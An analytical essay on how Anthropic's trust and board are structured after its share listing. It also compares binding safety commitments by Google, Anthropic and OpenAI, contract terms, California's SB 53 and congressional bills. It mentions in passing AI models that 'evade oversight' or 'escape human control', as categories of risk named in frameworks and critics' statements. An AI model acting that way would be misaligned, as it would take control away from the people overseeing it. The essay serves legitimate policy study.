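If the trust ended too, the staggered terms would slow a takeover, because the seven seats come up in groups of two or three and a new majority owner would need two annual elections to win control of the board. Reuters reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit, even if Class T passed to someone with no commitment to the mission. But an owner with a majority of the votes might then be able to remove those provisions, since Delaware no longer requires a supermajority for a company to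 stop being a PBC. Requiring a stockholder vote of at least two thirds to leave the PBC form would protect the mission once both of its guardians had gone.

### If the trustees want a director whom management opposes

Suppose the trustees want to appoint an AI safety researcher who thinks Anthropic should delay its next model. For three of their four seats, they can elect the researcher directly. For the fourth, held by a "designated" director, the board's nominating committee can refuse their choice and send the question to a vote of employees. The committee can do the same if the trustees want to dismiss that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chair of its board, sits on the committee. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies with a controlling stockholder, such as Anthropic.

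A dispute over one seat could decide who controls the board. If the directors chosen by the trust and those chosen by the founders always voted in two blocs, the results would be:

| The designated seat | Trust's bloc | Founders' bloc | Who prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A director loyal to the trust holds it | 4 | 3 | The trust's directors |
| Nobody holds it | 3 | 3 | The chief executive, who could break ties under the October charter |
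| A director who sides with management holds it | 3 | 4 | The founders' directors |

This is the best support for Mowshowitz's reading. The founders control three seats, and employees can help them keep the trustees' candidate out of a fourth. If the October rule on ties survived the listing, management would not need an ally in that seat, because leaving it empty would be enough. But directors don't vote in fixed blocs, and one chosen by the founders might well support a delay.

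The trustees could reduce the problem by putting their most controversial candidates in the three seats that nobody can contest, and somebody the staff respect in the fourth. If that director came to agree with management, the trustees would still lose their majority, because they would need the employees' support to appoint a replacement.

The employee vote resembles what happened at OpenAI in 2023, when staff brought Sam Altman back by threatening to resign. 凤凰网 suggests that Anthropic has turned this kind of power into a formal rule. A formal vote is better than a staff revolt, since the trustees can put their case to employees before the company is in danger of collapse. Many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they might support a candidate who wanted more caution. But employees who own shares would lose money if a delay lowered the share price. A secret ballot would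 help those who disagreed with their managers.

### What the trustees have done

In April 2026 the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, which gave the trust's four choices a majority of the board. Jay Kreps, one of the four, resigned in May. His seat was still empty in late October, so the trust went at least five months without the majority it was designed to secure. The trustees might have been looking for an excellent candidate, but they should not have left the deciding seat empty for so long while the company was preparing to sell shares.

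They also give advice, and reportedly advised Anthropic in April on limiting the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to hack software. Outsiders do not know what the advice was or whether management would have done the same without it, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen in a disagreement.

The trust's power to stop such a release is indirect. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the registration statement, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They receive advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and could then press their directors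 to object, or replace those directors. This might work for a decision that takes months, but it would probably be too slow for a release planned for next week. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on a dangerous release.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). He left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that he did anything improper. But trustees who can take senior jobs at the company may have a financial interest in pleasing its managers, even if they own no shares. The trust could bar trustees from working for Anthropic for several years after they leave the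 trust.

### Three views of the arrangement

Anthropic says its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". A stronger argument for its arrangement is that the founders and the trustees have different weaknesses. The founders understand the technology but have large fortunes tied to it, while the trustees have no financial stake but know less about the company. An investor who wanted to change Anthropic's direction would have to win over both. This protects well against a hostile takeover but less well against a mistake they all share, since the founders helped to choose the first trustees and may have picked people who think as they do.

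Public investors object that they have almost no control over the company, although they own much of it. The registration statement warns that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Their objection is strongest on matters unrelated to safety. If the founders wasted money or kept an incompetent manager, the investors' votes could not stop them, although the trust's directors could. The staggered board that comes after the founders would also make directors slower to respond, and most large US companies have given up such boards.

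Anthropic can reply that investors knew the terms when they bought. This argument from consent works well for private institutions. Founder control is also common. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. Those figures don't prove that founder control improves performance, because founders can most easily demand extra votes when investors are already eager to buy.

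Critics concerned with safety think the trustees are the wrong people or have the wrong powers. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve and Christopher Stubbs is an astrophysicist. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the first trustees, but none of the current four has made a career in AI alignment. The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board has two members, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors.

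Trustees mainly have to judge people and evidence, and an economist or a physicist may do this well. But they must also recognise when managers are wrong about a technical danger, and at present they would depend on those managers or on hired advisers to do so. The trust's fifth seat was vacant at the time of the listing, so the trustees could appoint someone with technical expertise without replacing anybody.

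Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Trustees who thought the plan too dangerous would have to oppose the company's central strategy, which is much harder than delaying one product. The public does not know whether they objected in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

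### Anthropic's five choices

Anthropic's written terms are weaker than OpenAI's on safety decisions, which matter most. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they make these decisions, while Anthropic's must balance it against stockholders' interests. Anthropic should adopt a rule like OpenAI's and define which decisions the rule covers. Anthropic also kept the trust agreement private for at least three years, so outsiders could not check what the trustees had promised to do.

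The difficulty of changing the terms depends too much on who wants the change. Investors can rarely reach the required 85%, but the trustees and a friendly board could end the trust by agreement. A better rule would require two votes at least a year apart, with new trustees joining in between, and approval from a court or another independent body. Investors should also be able to remove a trustee for proven misconduct without abolishing the trust.

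Control of Anthropic is well protected from the market but only partly protected from management. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of its company, while Anthropic's trust appoints four of seven, one of whom employees can reject. But nine people sit on both of OpenAI's boards, whereas Anthropic's trustees do not serve on the company's board, so they would be judging other people's decisions rather than their own. If employees approved one of the founders' three directors instead of one of the trust's four, staff would keep their voice and the trust would have a secure majority.

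Succession depends heavily on a few people's character, which Frazier calls "a gamble of sorts". Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewal, and a majority of them chooses new trustees. A majority could therefore drop a dissenting colleague within a year. The trustees of Alcor's original fund for frozen patients have staggered five-year terms and are much harder to remove. Anthropic's trustees need similar security, and an outside scientific or public body should appoint at least one of them.

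The listing improved enforcement in one way, because plaintiffs now need only $2 million worth of shares to sue over the balance between mission and profit. In May 2026, when Anthropic was unlisted and valued at $965 billion, they would have needed about $19 billion worth. Such a suit would still be hard to win, but it could force the company to disclose how it made a decision.

Anthropic could afford a few months without a new model, but a pause of years would be very difficult. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the listing, and Zinner says the listing added about $117 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $67 billion at an annual rate. But Anthropic also has contracts worth roughly $900 billion, mostly for computing, of which $70.7 billion falls due within a year, and Google can tie part of its funding to revenue targets. If trustees wanted to stop for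 years, Anthropic would have to break or renegotiate most of those contracts. Trustees should therefore review large computing contracts before Anthropic signs them, because each one makes a later pause more expensive.

The trustees need money of their own for this work. The charitable fund that holds 5% of Anthropic was worth about $70 billion at the offer price, but it is separate from the trust. Less than half a percent of that sum would permanently pay for ten analysts who reported to the trustees rather than to the managers they were checking.

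## Binding what AI developers do

Ten analysts could tell Anthropic's trustees whether the company was keeping its safety promises, but they could not stop the company from changing those promises. The trust governs who controls the company and leaves each decision to the people in charge. A promise about conduct, such as never building weapons, instead settles a decision in advance. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its best-known promise about conduct while its trust stayed in place.

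| Kind of promise | Example | Who can change it | Who outside the company can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published principles | Google's AI principles | Google | Usually nobody |
| Voluntary safety framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust | Usually nobody |
| Contract | Limits on how a customer may use a model | Both parties together | The other party |
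| Statute | California's SB 53 | The legislature | The attorney general |

### Google's pledge on weapons

EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) traces Google's AI pledge to the 2018 outcry over Project Maven, a contract with the US Defense Department. Google did not renew the contract, and it published a list of things it would not do with AI. The list included weapons and technology for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", according to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025). The February 2025 version replaces the list with a promise of human oversight and due diligence, in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

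Google's stated reason was that "democracies should lead in AI development" (Fortune, 2025). This is a serious argument for doing some military work, but it does not explain why Google also dropped the pledge on surveillance. A company that wants democracies to lead could still refuse to build surveillance that breaks international norms. Senator Edward Markey's office complained that Google's announcement barely mentioned what it had removed. A justified revision would have named the military uses that Google now accepted and kept the rest of the ban. The new wording is so loose that outsiders would struggle to show a breach, so Google seems to have given up more of its pledges than its reason required.

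DeepMind's founders had tried to avoid relying on Google's promises. The Wall Street Journal's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (Olson, 2021) describes years of talks about giving DeepMind an independent legal structure. The founders proposed, among other ideas, a structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021. Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

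Independence would have replaced a promise about weapons work with a rule giving DeepMind's own board control over it. But the founders asked for independence after selling the company to Google, which was by then paying the laboratory's bills and had little to gain by agreeing. Founders who want such a structure should make it a condition of the sale.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In a safety framework, a developer lists dangerous abilities that its models might gain and the safeguards it will need if they do. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have followed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

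Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strictest safeguards are now recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It fears that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

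Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so crossing one did little to persuade governments to act. The US government had also shifted its focus towards competitiveness. Some safeguards were beyond what any company could achieve alone, and the research organisation RAND considers the highest of its security levels "currently not possible" for developers.

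The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version, in 2024, broadened this exception to cover cases where a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic did not correct people who thought the promise was binding. The 2024 change looks more like drift than the 2026 change does.

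The 2026 revision mainly changed what happens when nobody knows how careful Anthropic's rivals are. Before, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless it could show that a rival lacked them. Now it promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic will usually have neither kind of evidence, and may then go ahead.

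The new policy adds a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The report must cover models that Anthropic uses only internally if they pose significant extra risks. If Anthropic justifies going ahead by arguing that rivals create much of the danger anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to prefer an honest account of Anthropic's limits to a promise that it would not keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and assesses its own performance.

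Others were harsher. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety". In November, the day before Anthropic listed its shares, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which has since gained more than 1,000 signatures, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Its signatories say that Anthropic "has quietly weakened its safety pledges" and is racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control.

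"Quietly" is an unfair description of the February revision, which Anthropic explained publicly at some length. The accusation of racing is much harder to answer, because fear of falling behind was Anthropic's main reason for the change. According to Semafor, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would later want to be free. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before anything had tested it. Anthropic gave in to competition, although its argument about the limits of acting alone is a serious one.

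### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to "halt further development" of any model that reaches a "Critical" level of danger until the company has specified adequate safeguards. It may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm the facts rigorously, admit the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote.

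In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI still uses the earlier framework, but the two differ in important ways.

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the most dangerous level | OpenAI halts development until it has specified safeguards | OpenAI does not release the model unless safeguards make the risk acceptable |
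| Outside testers | OpenAI "will work with" them if it thinks a release needs deeper testing and they are available | OpenAI "may solicit" their input |
| Models that only OpenAI uses | Covers significant agents | Covers some, for the risk that they evade oversight |
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
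| Manipulation of the public | Left to other policies | Covered, though the approach is "exploratory" |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework "watered-down". It does require less of OpenAI, but it also covers much smaller disasters. The older promise on outside testing was not very firm either, because OpenAI decided when a release needed it. OpenAI (2026) answers that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and goes beyond what the law requires. But this means that OpenAI's strictest promises are in the framework that is harder to enforce, since the fines it faces are for breaking the newer one.

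On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model had reached the older framework's Critical level for hacking. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company had paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting the main one on 28 August. This is evidence that a voluntary framework can affect a company's behaviour even when it delays a valuable product.

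However, OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became that dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the document in August, and Not For Private Gain found the 2025 text still in place after OpenAI had classed Astra as Critical. OpenAI therefore chose the conditions for resuming work while waiting to resume. Although it can reasonably reply that nobody in 2025 could have specified safeguards for a model that did not exist, the framework called for a review at least once a year, and letting it go out of date looks like drift. The newer framework is better understood as an effort to comply with the law while limiting what OpenAI could be fined for.

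### A promise that neither company keeps alone

Competition can lead companies to break a promise that they would all like to keep. Suppose two companies have each promised to test new models for three months before release. The scores below cover everything a company cares about, including profit and avoiding a disaster.

| | Company B keeps the promise | Company B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A keeps the promise** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 7 |
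| **Company A drops it** | A gets 7, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B keeps the promise, A does better by keeping it too, getting 10 instead of 7. If B drops it, A does better by dropping it too, getting 4 instead of 0. A's decision therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to keep the promise. If that probability is p, keeping the promise is worth 10p to A on average and dropping it is worth 7p + 4(1 − p), so A should keep it only if p is above 4/7, or about 57%.

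This becomes harder with more companies. Suppose one careless rival is enough to spoil the arrangement, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word. Five rivals will all keep their word 59% of the time, but six will do so only 53% of the time, which is too low for A to keep the promise. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter describes how developers who loosen their commitments can speed up the race and give everyone else a reason to loosen theirs.

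If being the only company to drop the promise were worth 12 instead of 7, A would drop it whatever B did, and trust would no longer help. With a fine of 3 for dropping the promise, each company would again keep it if the other did. With a fine of 5, each would keep it even if the other did not.

Anthropic's argument fits the original table if its rivals would also be careful given enough assurance. Public promises with clear conditions could then do a lot of good. If one company expects to dominate the world economy by finishing first, the version with the larger prize is closer to the truth, and only an outside penalty or a smaller prize would help. Nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence which version applies.

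### Contracts and conditional promises

A contract is stronger than a framework because the company cannot change it alone, but the other party has to agree to it. Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to agree not to use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, although a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional.

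Here Anthropic kept a promise when rivals would not. Google agreed to classified work with the Pentagon, and OpenAI has a Pentagon contract too. Anthropic suffered for it, but its revenue kept growing, so a company that keeps a promise when its rivals do not does not always end up with the zero in the table. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, suggests one reason is that Anthropic mostly sells to businesses such as banks and insurers, and that its trade is "trust and predictability". Refusing one customer still harms a company far less than pausing development, which would affect all its customers.

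OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, makes a more ambitious promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. It names nobody outside OpenAI to decide whether a rival is close enough or careful enough. OpenAI, whose investors would want it to keep competing, could therefore avoid the promise by disputing either point.

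According to Not For Private Gain, the agreements with the two attorneys general require OpenAI's company to adopt the Charter as its principles, which gives those officials grounds to ask about the clause. The campaign wants OpenAI to confirm that it still accepts the clause and explain how it would carry it out. For the commitment to be serious, OpenAI would have to name an independent panel to decide whether the clause has been triggered, and settle in advance what would happen to its staff, computing contracts and investors. Lawyers would also have to check that two leading companies could work together without breaking competition law.

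*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes instead that AI companies sign a binding commitment to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits, for example those above 1% of world output. Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company promises half of its annual profit above the 1% threshold. The threshold would be $1.2 trillion, several times what any company has earned in a year, and the company would owe $400 billion on a profit of $2 trillion. If the company thought it had a 1% chance of earning $2 trillion in a given year, and otherwise expected to stay below the threshold, the promise would cost it $4 billion a year on average.

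Signing the promise therefore costs a company fairly little, but keeping it could cost an enormous amount. OpenAI's caps on investors' returns worked in a similar way, and OpenAI gave them up when very large profits began to look plausible. A windfall clause should therefore give somebody outside the company a right to payment that the board cannot cancel, and it would have to stop the company from moving its profits to a business that had never signed. A clause that held could reduce the incentive to race, because the winner would keep less of the profit. But it would not make a company test its models properly, and it would not help if a disaster came before the profits.

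### California's SB 53

Law can make a voluntary promise binding by punishing a company that breaks it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Developers may revise their framework, but they must publish and explain any important change within 30 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

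At its rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A fine of that size would be close to zero in the payoff example. The law may still matter because violations are public, and because companies must report serious safety incidents and must not mislead people about how they manage catastrophic risk. Gadinis thinks the rules companies make for themselves are weakest at monitoring and disclosing failures, since people inside a failing company often know about the failure long before outsiders do.

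SB 53 leaves much of the framework's content to the developer, so a company that promises more has more commitments it could breach. A cautious lawyer would probably recommend a narrower framework like OpenAI's. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, as Williams and Freund note. Both companies kept their voluntary policies and now have some duties that they cannot simply drop, so this does not show that the law made safety worse. But legislators who want strong promises have to set a minimum themselves. They could also require a waiting period before a developer weakens its framework, so that critics could object before the change instead of 30 days after it.

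### Binding every developer at once

A statute that binds all the main developers deals directly with the problem in the payoff example, and several of them now say they want one. In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework that would build on state safety laws, an approach the Institute for Security and Technology calls "reverse federalism". Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

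Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, recommends that before approving any launch, boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost, including computing bills and obligations to customers. Companies that did this now would learn whether they could afford Amodei's wait and would be less likely to lobby against it in a panic later.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). *The MisAnthropic Statement* similarly accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Capture is a real danger, because large companies can afford compliance staff that a new competitor cannot, and a regulator that needs experts may hire them from the companies it regulates. But a company's support for a rule does not prove capture. A compulsory wait between generations of models would hurt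 the leading company most, because its rivals could use the time to catch up, so this part of the plan is an odd choice for a leader trying to protect its position. Requiring expensive paperwork from every small developer would be much more suspicious. Congress could reduce the risk by exempting small developers, paying the regulator's staff well and limiting how soon they could move to a company they had overseen.

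Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the three main proposals in Congress as of 4 December, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast models' abilities grow.

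Any of these laws would be far harder for a company to escape than its own policy, but a later Congress could repeal it, and wealthy companies would have reason to ask for that. A US law also might not bind Chinese developers. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University asks in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) whether competition from open Chinese models will lead American companies to rethink their guardrails. Congress would face the same pressure, so a lasting law probably needs some agreement with China, or at least a way to check what developers there are doing.

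Legislation can also be too slow. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework went out of date in less time. Congress would do better to put the duties and penalties in the statute and let the regulator update the technical thresholds, provided that the regulator publishes a reason for each change and outsiders can challenge the change in court.
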